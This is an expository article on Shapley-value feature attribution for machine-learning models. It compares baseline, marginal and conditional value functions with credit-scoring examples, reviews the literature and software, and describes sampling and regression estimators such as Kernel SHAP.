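# Conditional and causal feature attribution for high-dimensional models: promise and practice

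## Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will default. The model takes a few dozen facts about the applicant, called features (income, debts, missed payments, years at the present address), and returns a percentage. A feature attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative number for its share of that percentage. The explained input is the case whose prediction someone wants to understand, here one applicant. The best-known methods guarantee that the shares sum to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

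Feature attributions are useful when someone must give reasons for a decision. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) mentions two legal sources of this requirement: the notices that US lenders must send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection regulation.

Attribution is straightforward for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The simplest method gives each feature its weight times its value. Chen and colleagues point out that this implicitly compares the value with zero, which is often an arbitrary point on the scale. If one compares with the average instead, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For example, if each thousand euros of debt adds half a percentage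 point of risk and the average debt is 10,000 euros, an applicant who owes 30,000 euros gets a share of 10 percentage points for debt.

This shortcut doesn't work for most models in use today. In a large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees, the effect of debt can depend on income, missed payments and many other features. If debt raises the risk sharply only for people who have also missed payments, part of the rise is due to both features together, and someone has to decide how to divide it between them.

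### Dividing a joint result

Lloyd Shapley solved this kind of problem in 1953, for games in which players earn something together and each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. The crop depends on how many peasants work the field, and without the landlord there is no crop. Shapley imagined the players arriving one at a time in random order, and credited each with the amount by which the crop grows when they arrive, averaged over all orders. For example, if the landlord arrives after three peasants, he adds the whole crop that three peasants can raise, and each of those peasants adds nothing.

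To carry this over to a model, let the features be the players and the prediction be the crop. A coalition is a subset of the features: the calculation treats these as known and the rest as removed. A value function is the rule v(S) that gives the model's output when only the features in coalition S are known. With every feature known, v is the model's actual prediction for the explained input. With none known, v is usually the average prediction, the natural guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. The Shapley value of feature i is then

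φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the number that feature i receives, and d is the number of features in the model. The sum (Σ) runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when i becomes known in addition to the features in S. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

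*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the first bracket is a weight obtained by counting the orders in which features can be added. Of the d! possible orders, |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! have the members of S first, then i, then the remaining features. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature coalitions has 1/6, and the coalition of both other features has 1/3.

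To illustrate the formula, suppose the bank's model uses only missed payments (feature 1) and debt (feature 2). Suppose also that v, in percentage points of risk, is 10 when neither feature is known, 30 when only missed payments are known, 20 when only debt is known and 60 when both are known.

| Order of arrival | Added by missed payments | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
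| Debt first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The shares of 30 and 20 add up to 50, the difference between this applicant's risk of 60 and the average risk of 10. Each feature contributes more when it is added second, because the two reinforce each other in this model, and averaging over both orders evens out this advantage.

### Four axioms, one solution

Shapley justified averaging over arrival orders with a theorem. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) states the theorem in its usual modern form, with four conditions (axioms) on how to turn a value function into shares.

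- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Linearity, the least intuitive of the four, is useful when models are combined. If the bank averages the outputs of two models and handles removed features the same way for both, an applicant's attribution under the combined model is the average of their attributions under the two models.

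The formula above is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies all four axioms for every possible v. The example shows why. Of the 50 points, missed payments alone bring 20, debt alone brings 10, and the remaining 20 appear only when both are known. So v is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, debt is a dummy, so missed payments get all 20 points. In the second, missed payments are the dummy, so debt gets all 10. In the third, the features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give 10 to each. By linearity, the shares add up to 30 for missed payments and 20 for debt, as before. Sarpong and Commey sketch the same argument for any number of features. Every value function is a weighted sum of games in which a fixed group of features produces a gain only when all its members are present, and the axioms determine the division in each of those games.

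The equal split of the joint 20 points is a convention about fairness and does not correspond to anything inside the model. Game theorists have other conventions, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight and whose shares do not generally add up to the total.

### The SHAP proposal

Researchers applied this idea to prediction models well before it became popular. Sarpong and Commey credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with an early version for individual predictions, which divided the change from the expected output among the features and sampled coalitions to reduce computation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name most practitioners use, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and their software package has the same name.

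Lundberg and Lee claimed that six existing methods share one form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. Of the others, LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input being explained. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network, layer by layer.

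Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution of that form has three properties. Under local accuracy, the starting value and the shares add up to the model's output for the explained input. Under missingness, a feature absent from the explained input receives zero. Under consistency, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's share must not fall. The solution is again the Shapley value, and the proof builds on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. Lundberg and Lee concluded that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

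Lundberg and Lee also tested how people assign credit, using participants recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirty participants considered a sickness score that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever or cough, 2 when the patient has both and 0 otherwise, and divided a score of 2 between the symptoms. Another 52 divided a profit of $5 among three men whose winnings depended on the best result any of them achieved, where the three had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. Shapley's formula gives 1 and 1 in the first case, and $3, $2 and nothing in the second. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This support is modest because both problems are very simple and their descriptions tell participants what every coalition is worth. For example, a participant knows what a patient with only a fever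 would score. The studies therefore test how people divide a known v, which a bank's analyst does not have at the start.

### How many features are many

The computational tests in the same paper used a decision tree with 10 features, a tree that used three of the 100 features in its data set, and images of handwritten digits in which each of the 784 pixels was a feature. "High-dimensional" has no agreed threshold in this field, but these tests cover most of the range it describes. Ordinary tables with a few dozen columns are at the lower end. At the upper end, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, has about 50,000 pixels, and a prompt for a language model can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments the model takes as input.

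Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so even a few dozen columns count as many. Two features have four coalitions, 20 have just over a million, and the pixels in an image of one digit have so many that the count is 237 digits long. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact evaluation at about 20 features in general, so a credit table with 40 columns is well beyond it. Olsen and Christensen wanted to evaluate every coalition, so they used only small tables, with eight features in their simulations.

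Users can reduce the count by merging features. LIME, for instance, usually works on patches of neighbouring pixels. The attribution then applies to patches, and whoever draws their borders chooses the players before any calculation starts.

### What the axioms leave open

The four axioms determine how to divide a given v among the features, but not what v should be. None of them refers to the model, the data or the applicant. Even the dummy axiom concerns features that never change v, which may differ from the features that the model ignores.

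In the two-feature example, the data fix the average of 10 and the model fixes the prediction of 60, but the figures for one feature known alone depend on a choice by the analyst. Most models, as Lundberg and Lee note, cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input, so the analyst has to substitute something for the missing feature. Suppose another rule for filling the gap gives 40 instead of 20 for debt alone, with the model and all other figures unchanged. Missed payments then add 20 in either order and debt adds 30, so their shares change from 30 and 20 to 20 and 30. Both attributions satisfy every axiom and sum to 50, but the main reason given to an applicant changes from missed payments to debt.

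Lundberg and Lee's theorem carries the same condition, since it holds for a given way of turning coalitions into model inputs. Sarpong and Commey remark that the theorem leaves the choice of v open, and Chen and colleagues write that machine-learning models "are not coalitional games by default". Lundberg and Lee themselves chose v to be the model's expected output given the known feature values. To simplify the calculation, they then allowed the assumption that features are independent, which few real tabular datasets satisfy.

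Shapley cautioned that a function of this kind is not always an adequate description of a game. In his cornfield example, one could at least weigh the crop that three labourers raise. But a credit model with only two of its 40 features known has no output until somebody decides what to enter for the other 38. The formula requires a value of v for every subset of the 40 features, which is more than a trillion values. The prediction and the average prediction provide only two of these, for the full set and the empty set.

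## Choosing what it means to remove a feature

Three rules for filling in removed features are in common use, and a small example shows how their attributions differ.

Suppose a bank's scoring model receives two features, income (x₁) and monthly rent (x₂), but uses only income, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their average. People with higher incomes tend to pay higher rents, and the correlation is 0.8. We want to explain the score of an applicant whose income and rent are both one standard deviation above average, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. This applicant's score is 1 and the average score is 0, so there is one point to divide between income and rent.

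### Three value functions

Let S be the coalition of known features and R the remaining features, which the analyst removes. Let x_S be the explained input's values for the features in S.

- Baseline attribution uses v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is a fixed reference input. Each removed feature takes its reference value.
- Marginal attribution uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The analyst draws the removed features from the data without regard to the known ones, runs the model on each resulting combination and averages the outputs (E stands for this average).
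- Conditional attribution uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The vertical bar means "given that". The analyst draws the removed features only from cases that share the explained input's known values.

In the example, the marginal and conditional rules disagree about only one coalition, the one in which rent is known and income is not.

| Known features | Baseline (average applicant) | Marginal | Conditional |
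|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rent | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of income | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share of rent | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

When only rent is known, the marginal rule averages the score over the incomes of all applicants, which gives 0. The conditional rule averages only over applicants whose rent is 1, and their average income is 0.8. Under this rule, if rent is revealed first, it adds 0.8 and income adds the remaining 0.2. If income is revealed first, it adds 1 and rent adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 for income and 0.4 for rent, although the model does not use rent.

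*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula for a linear model with two standardized features. In this model, rent's share is the applicant's rent multiplied by half the correlation. With perfect correlation, this applicant's income and rent would get half a point each. With no correlation, rent would get nothing and the conditional result would equal the marginal one. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) notes that the two versions are always equal when features are independent.

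Baseline attribution is the simplest to compute, but it depends heavily on the reference input. If the bank compares this applicant with someone whose income is 2 instead of 0, income's share changes from 1 to −1. Chen, Covert and colleagues show that even the coding of a column matters, using an example in which they explain a man's prediction with a reference input of all zeros. His gender gets a share of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model.

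The freedom to choose a reference can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that a rejected loan applicant may want an explanation that covers only what they can change. The analyst can exclude age, for example, by choosing a reference person of the same age, so that age receives no attribution. When no single reference is compelling, they propose averaging the attributions over many references. If the references come from the data, the result is marginal attribution.

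This lets us estimate the marginal version with little computation. We take a sample of rows from the data, paste the applicant's known values into each and average the model's outputs. The explanation depends on which rows we choose. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that with a sample of older men, the explanation is of why this person's prediction differs from those for older men.

The marginal rule ignores the link between known and removed features but keeps the links among the removed ones, because it takes their values from the same row. Some earlier methods drew every feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show how much this can change the result, using a model that multiplies two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 over real rows and 0.25 if the analyst draws each feature separately, so the total to be divided among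 the features also differs.

### The label "interventional"

Much of the literature and software calls marginal attribution "interventional". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the name by distinguishing an applicant's real attributes from the numbers in the model's input fields. Typing a new number into the income field doesn't change the rent field, however incomes and rents are related in the world. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the variables in S from outside instead of observing them. Janzing and colleagues showed that when the input fields are set this way, the model's expected output is exactly the marginal expectation, so the analyst doesn't need to know whether income affects rent.

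However, the name "interventional" suggests more than marginal attribution does. A pay rise might lead someone to rent a larger flat, and marginal attribution leaves out such effects of one feature on another. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to assuming a causal graph with no arrows between features, and they prefer the name "marginal" to avoid ambiguity.

The word "interventional" remains ambiguous. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses it for the marginal expectation. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for replacement values that follow the causal structure of the data, which is causal attribution and requires a causal graph. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists two of the best-known papers in favour of conditioning as examples of the interventional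 approach. Readers who see the word should therefore check how the method fills in the removed features.

### Inputs that real data would not contain

The marginal version gave the more intuitive answer for the income model, but its main weakness is that it evaluates a model on off-distribution inputs, for which the model has had almost no training data. In the same data, income and rent differ by more than 2 in about 0.16% of real rows, but in about 16% of rows when the two are drawn independently. The figures are similar for this applicant, whose income is 1. About 16% of randomly drawn rents are more than 2 away from that income, compared with 0.15% among real people with the same income.

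This does no harm when f is exactly x₁, because the formula is the same everywhere. But suppose a flexible model has learned to output income for ordinary applicants and outputs 10 whenever income and rent differ by more than 2. Only about one real applicant in 640 is affected, so the two models would look almost the same in use. The marginal shares nevertheless change from 1 and 0 to 0.79 and 0.19, almost entirely because of the model's behaviour on combinations of income and rent that real applicants rarely have. The conditional shares hardly change, from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.59 and 0.39.

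*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warned that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and extended a popular estimation method to handle dependence. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) made a more detailed case for conditioning. The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that real data occupy. With images of handwritten digits, for example, the marginal rule pastes some pixels of one digit onto another, and the result often looks like neither.

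Frye and colleagues also argued that marginal attribution can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If one feature is an exact function of the others, anyone can rewrite the model without it and not change any real prediction. In the example, if rent always equalled income, the bank could replace f = x₁ with f = x₂. Every applicant would keep the same score, but marginal attribution would move all the credit from income to rent. Conditional attribution gives the same result for any two models that agree on all real data, because it evaluates them only there.

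Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on dependence on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, yet its average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero. Conditional attribution gave similar results for both models. A developer could therefore remove sex from the marginal explanation given to an auditor who looks for discrimination, while keeping nearly all of the model's decisions.

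A second test used artificial data for which the correct explanation was known in advance. Each data point had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, apart from some noise. In 1% of points, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest shares. Marginal attribution was wrong in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because it mixes values from different rows and so creates new outliers that the model reacts to. The conditional version had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The test is harder on the marginal version than most applications would be, since an outlier detector is designed to respond to unusual combinations.

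Another argument for the conditional approach comes from probability theory. Someone who knows only that the applicant's rent is 1 should expect a score of 0.8, the average for people with this rent. The marginal figure of 0 does not reflect this information. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), Covert and colleagues argued in 2021 that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

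### Credit for features the model ignores

Janzing and colleagues rejected conditioning because it gives credit to irrelevant inputs. Their example is a simpler version of income and rent: two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that outputs the first. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives the second feature 0.25, half the difference between the output (1) and its average (0.5). Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their software approximated it with the marginal expectation, which Janzing and colleagues concluded was the right one to use. On this view, trying to improve SHAP by modelling the dependence between features makes it worse.

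The conditional result doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because rent carries information about income and so changes v. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore proposed a stricter version, in which a feature gets zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Marginal and baseline attribution satisfy this condition, but conditional attribution does not. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients that used only three of the ten features, and conditional attribution also gave credit to the other seven. They warned that someone who had kept a feature out of a model for reasons of fairness could wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

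Conditional shares can also move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that outputs 100x + y and three equally likely cases, where (x, y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). In the case (1, 0), y gets a share of about 16. If y rises to 1, the output increases by one point, but y's share falls to about −8. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so it is good evidence of a high output. A person who read these shares as effects of y would think that raising y lowers the output.

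Conditioning is also difficult in practice because it requires other cases that share the applicant's known values, and with continuous features there may be none. If no one else in the bank's data has exactly this income or this rent, the average over exact matches includes only the applicant. Each feature alone then appears to determine the score, and income and rent get half a point each, whatever their correlation. Other ways of estimating the conditional distribution avoid this problem, but the attributions then depend on the estimate.

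Sundararajan and Najmi recommended baseline attribution and proved that, under some technical requirements, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the stricter dummy condition and two other conditions. The first is that a feature's units and zero point must not affect its share. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value must not reduce that feature's share. The theorem takes the reference input as given, so it does not help with choosing one. Baseline attribution also creates unrealistic inputs, such as photographs in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged.

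They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order has all three required properties but gives different shares. The theorem holds only if one also requires symmetry.

Janzing and colleagues supported their position with experiments on linear models, taking a feature's correct share to be its weight times its distance from the average, as in the debt example earlier. In simulated data and in measurements from smartphone sensors, marginal attribution came closer to this target than conditional attribution did. But for a linear model, this target is the marginal share by definition, so the result was almost guaranteed. Aas and colleagues' experiments have the opposite bias because they measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley values, which they called "the true Shapley values", so neither set of experiments can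 settle which version is right.

Frye and colleagues accept that the conditional version credits a feature for the information it carries, whether or not the model's formula contains that feature. They showed that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, the conditional value of a coalition approaches the true probability of the outcome given only the features in that coalition. They checked this on survey data with a model that used people's use of ten other drugs to predict whether they had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attribution of the full model. This is good evidence that the conditional version describes which features predict the outcome, but a bank's applicant may want to know something else.

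### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. It recommends the marginal version, which is "true to the model", for understanding how a particular model responds to its inputs, and the conditional version, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world from the model.

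To illustrate the first purpose, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by their shares. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. In the income example, an applicant who took rent's share of 0.4 as a reason to move to a more expensive flat would gain nothing, because the model ignores rent.

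This result was also predictable, because the model was linear in the log-odds of default, and in such a model a marginal share is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. The test shows that marginal shares predict what happens when someone edits the input fields, but real applicants who change one thing about their lives often change others at the same time.

For the second purpose, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and give the others zero weight. Ranking the genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal shares. Conditional shares can credit a gene that the model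 left out, which can help a biologist decide which genes to study next.

However, a simpler method did about as well: marginal attribution of an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Researchers can use this method if they are free to choose the model, but not if they must explain one already in use.

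The same work discusses using the conditional version to detect bias. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from four features, not including body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index a share, because it correlates with features the model uses. An auditor could use this method to test whether a model relies indirectly on a protected characteristic that its developers left out. But such a share shows only that the characteristic is informative about the prediction, not which feature the model uses in its place or whether that feature has a legitimate role in the decision. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that simpler checks, such as looking at correlations, can also find these substitutes.

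### Faults on both sides

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) called the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". They objected that, under conditioning, adding a redundant column changes the attributions, no matter how well one estimates the distribution.

Suppose the bank's data also contain annual rent, which is always twelve times monthly rent. The model still uses only income. Since either rent column alone now gives an expected score of 0.8, the shares become 0.47 for income and 0.27 for each rent column. The two rent columns together get 0.53, more than income, although nothing about the model or the applicant has changed. Marginal attribution still gives income the full point. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could give different results because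 the auditors listed different features.

Kumar and colleagues object to the marginal version because it depends on how the model extrapolates. Analysts often add features calculated from others, such as the product of two columns. If the calculation treats the two original features as known and draws their product at random, almost every resulting row is impossible. They also describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial rows that SHAP's sampling method creates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley-based explanations are suitable only in narrow settings where their interpretation is clear.

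Chen, Janizek and colleagues replied that each of the two versions is meaningful for its own purpose, so having both is not a fatal flaw. Chen, Covert and colleagues added that correlated features cause the same difficulty for many other methods. Even in ordinary linear regression, two sets of weights can fit data with correlated features equally well.

I think this answers the complaint that there are two versions, but each version still has its own fault. A bank describing its own model has good reason to use marginal attribution, but part of what it reports may come from applicants who could not exist. A scientist describing the data still has to decide which columns to include, and the shares depend on that decision.

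### A causal argument against conditioning

Rozenfeld tried to settle the dispute in favour of the marginal version by examining the causal assumptions behind conditioning. He showed that, for two features, the conditional shares are the average of the shares under two causal structures, one where the first feature affects the second and one where the second affects the first.

In the first story, income determines rent, so income gets 1 and rent gets 0, since rent adds nothing once income is known. In the second story, rent determines income, so rent gets 0.8 and income gets the 0.2 that it adds once rent is known. Averaging the two stories gives income 0.6 and rent 0.4, which is the conditional result. But the two stories cannot both be right, and the second is implausible, since raising a tenant's rent doesn't raise their salary. Rozenfeld concluded that conditioning treats correlation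 as causation and that analysts should not use it when features are correlated.

This is a strong argument against reading conditional shares as an account of what produced a score, but a weaker one against reading them as information about the score. An auditor or a scientist may want to know that people with this rent have an average score of 0.8, even though this is not a causal claim.

Rozenfeld attributes the faults of the marginal version to practical problems, either sparse data or models that extrapolate badly, and thinks analysts can often at least partly fix them. This seems too optimistic about the hiding of sensitive features. When one feature is an exact function of the others, collecting more data will never produce the missing combinations, so the data cannot determine how a model should behave on them. Other papers, including *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value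 Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), look for a compromise between the two versions.

### What the software computes

Many users don't make this choice and use whichever definition their software implements. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but their general-purpose estimation method, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and therefore computes marginal attributions.

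Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, reviewed the main Python and R packages, including shap, captum, DALEX and iml, and found that almost all of them still compute only marginal values. The likely reason is that conditional values take more computation. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, report that users normally choose the marginal version for computational reasons, except with tree-based models.

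For models made of decision trees, shap has a faster method, Tree SHAP, with two variants. The "interventional" variant computes the marginal version, and the "path-dependent" variant is meant to approximate the conditional one. When the path-dependent variant reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Jullum and colleagues warn that the results are often severely biased, and Frye and colleagues found that they were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones. As Kumar and colleagues explain, the trees contain no information about features they don't use. For a tree that splits only on income, the path-dependent variant would therefore give rent a share of zero instead of 0.4.

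A few packages offer real alternatives. The linear-model method in shap can compute both versions, using code that Chen, Janizek and colleagues wrote for features with a joint normal distribution. The shapiq package has a simple conditional option based on regression trees. The shapr package for R, which has a Python version called shaprpy, specializes in conditional attribution and offers several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. Version 1.0.8, described by its developers, Jullum and colleagues, can also compute causal attributions if the user supplies causal information.

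For the same income model, data and applicant, Kernel SHAP in the shap package would give shares close to 1 and 0, while shapr would give shares close to 0.6 and 0.4 if it estimated the distribution well. Users of either package could call their results "SHAP values". To interpret them, a reader needs to know the package, the method within it and the data from which it drew values for the removed features.

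## Summing over combinations of features

Baseline, marginal and conditional attribution compute v differently, but all apply the same Shapley formula, which requires v for every coalition. A model with d features has 2^d coalitions. With 14 features there are 16,384, which a computer can evaluate quickly if the model is fast. An image model that treats its input as 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹. At a billion evaluations per second, these would take about 10⁵⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

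Evaluating each coalition takes one model call in baseline attribution and many in marginal attribution. Conditional attribution also requires estimating a distribution for each coalition. Chen, Covert and colleagues distinguish two ways of avoiding the full sum. General methods estimate it from a sample of coalitions, and specialized methods use the structure of one type of model, such as a decision tree.

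### Sampling orders of arrival

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which features can become known, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it. This is permutation sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features known, so that v is the average prediction.
3. Make the features known one at a time, in that order, and compute v after each step.
4. Credit each feature with the change in v at its own step.
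5. Repeat with new orders and average each feature's credits.

One order takes about d evaluations of v. Its credits always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the estimated shares have the right total even after a single order. Chen and colleagues describe an older variant that draws separate orders for each feature. This variant needs twice as many evaluations and doesn't guarantee the right total, but it can use more of the evaluations on the features whose contributions vary most.

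In the two-feature credit model from the start, missed payments add 20 points of risk in one order and 40 in the other, so an estimate from a single order is always 10 points away from the true share of 30. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) gives the general rule that the variance of the estimate is the variance of a single contribution divided by the number of orders. The typical error in the credit model is therefore 10 points divided by the square root of the number of orders. It is 1 point with 100 orders and 0.1 points with 10,000, so each additional correct digit takes 100 times as much computation. Goldwasser and Hooker also warn that two runs of the same procedure can rank the features differently. If a bank reports only the main reasons for a decision, the reported reasons could change from one run to the next when two features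 have similar shares.

Suppose the bank's model has 100 features, and an analyst uses 1,000 orders and fills in the removed features from 100 rows of data for each coalition. Explaining one applicant then takes 1,000 × 100 × 100, or 10 million, model calls. If each call takes a thousandth of a second, the explanation takes almost three hours, and halving the error would take eleven hours.

The analyst can use these calls better by filling in from one random row per order instead of 100. The same 10 million calls then cover 100,000 orders, and each contribution is noisier but the average is still unbiased. For marginal attribution with a fixed number of calls, the error is never larger than with 100 rows, although the shares add up to the right total only approximately.

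Using each order together with its reverse also improves the estimate. In the credit model, an order and its reverse give missed payments 20 and 40, which average to the exact share of 30. A single pair also gives exact shares for any v in which features interact only two at a time, because the joint effect goes to one feature in one order and to the other in the reverse. With more complicated interactions some error remains, but Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which this method did almost as well as the best of several more elaborate sampling schemes.

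### Turning the sum into a regression

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's package, samples coalitions instead of orders. It looks for shares φ₁ to φ_d such that, for each coalition, the shares of the known features add up as closely as possible to the gain v(S) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition. The shares minimize

Σ k(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ ]²

The inner sum runs over the features j in S, and the shares of all features must add up to the full difference between the prediction and the average. The weight of a coalition is

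k(S) = (d − 1) / [ C × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C is the number of coalitions with the same size as S. With these weights, and with every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

We can check this in the credit model. Missed payments alone add 20 points, debt alone adds 10, and both together add 50. The two one-feature coalitions have the same weight, so we minimize (20 − φ₁)² + (10 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 50. The best fit splits the remaining 20 points equally between the two features, giving φ₁ = 30 and φ₂ = 20, as before.

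The regression is useful because it also gives an estimate when only some of the coalitions are available:

1. Compute v for the empty and the full coalition, which fixes the total.
2. Draw a coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)], then pick that many features at random.
3. Compute v for this coalition and, in most modern versions, for its complement, the coalition of all the other features.
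4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then solve the regression for the sampled coalitions.

Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. According to Olsen and Jullum, the shap library therefore includes all coalitions of the most extreme sizes if the budget allows and samples only the rest. With ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions, it includes all 20 coalitions of sizes one and nine and draws the other 80 at random.

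Olsen and Jullum prefer Kernel SHAP to permutation sampling because every computed value of v helps determine all the shares. In permutation sampling, a value affects only the shares of the feature that just became known and the next one.

A benchmark by Chen and colleagues partly supports this. They used tree models, for which they could compute the exact baseline attributions, and measured how quickly each method approached them. Kernel SHAP with complements was fastest on data with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that handled each feature separately and concentrated on the most variable ones were faster. They suspected that this was because large tables contain many features with almost no effect. When they added 100 useless features to the ten-feature data, convergence slowed, but least for the methods that concentrate on the most variable features.

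### Getting more from each evaluation

Since computing v takes most of the time, much recent work tries to reach the same accuracy with fewer evaluations. Adding complements is one of the simplest and most effective ways to do this. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that it cut the squared error of their estimator by a factor of about four or more at every sample size they tried.

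That estimator, Leverage SHAP, changes how often coalitions of each size appear in the sample. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter proved that, in this regression, sampling by these scores means drawing every coalition size equally often. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. On eight datasets, with ten evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP's average squared error was 29% to 92% lower than that of the shap library's Kernel SHAP, except on one small dataset where both were essentially exact.

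Musco and Witter also proved that the number of evaluations needs to grow only in proportion to d log d, slightly faster than the number of features, d. However, their guarantee covers the regression's fit, and the error in the shares also depends on how much the features interact. If v is close to a sum of separate effects, a small sample is enough. In their experiments, all the regression methods became less accurate as v moved away from such a sum. They note that later work has established guarantees for Kernel SHAP too.

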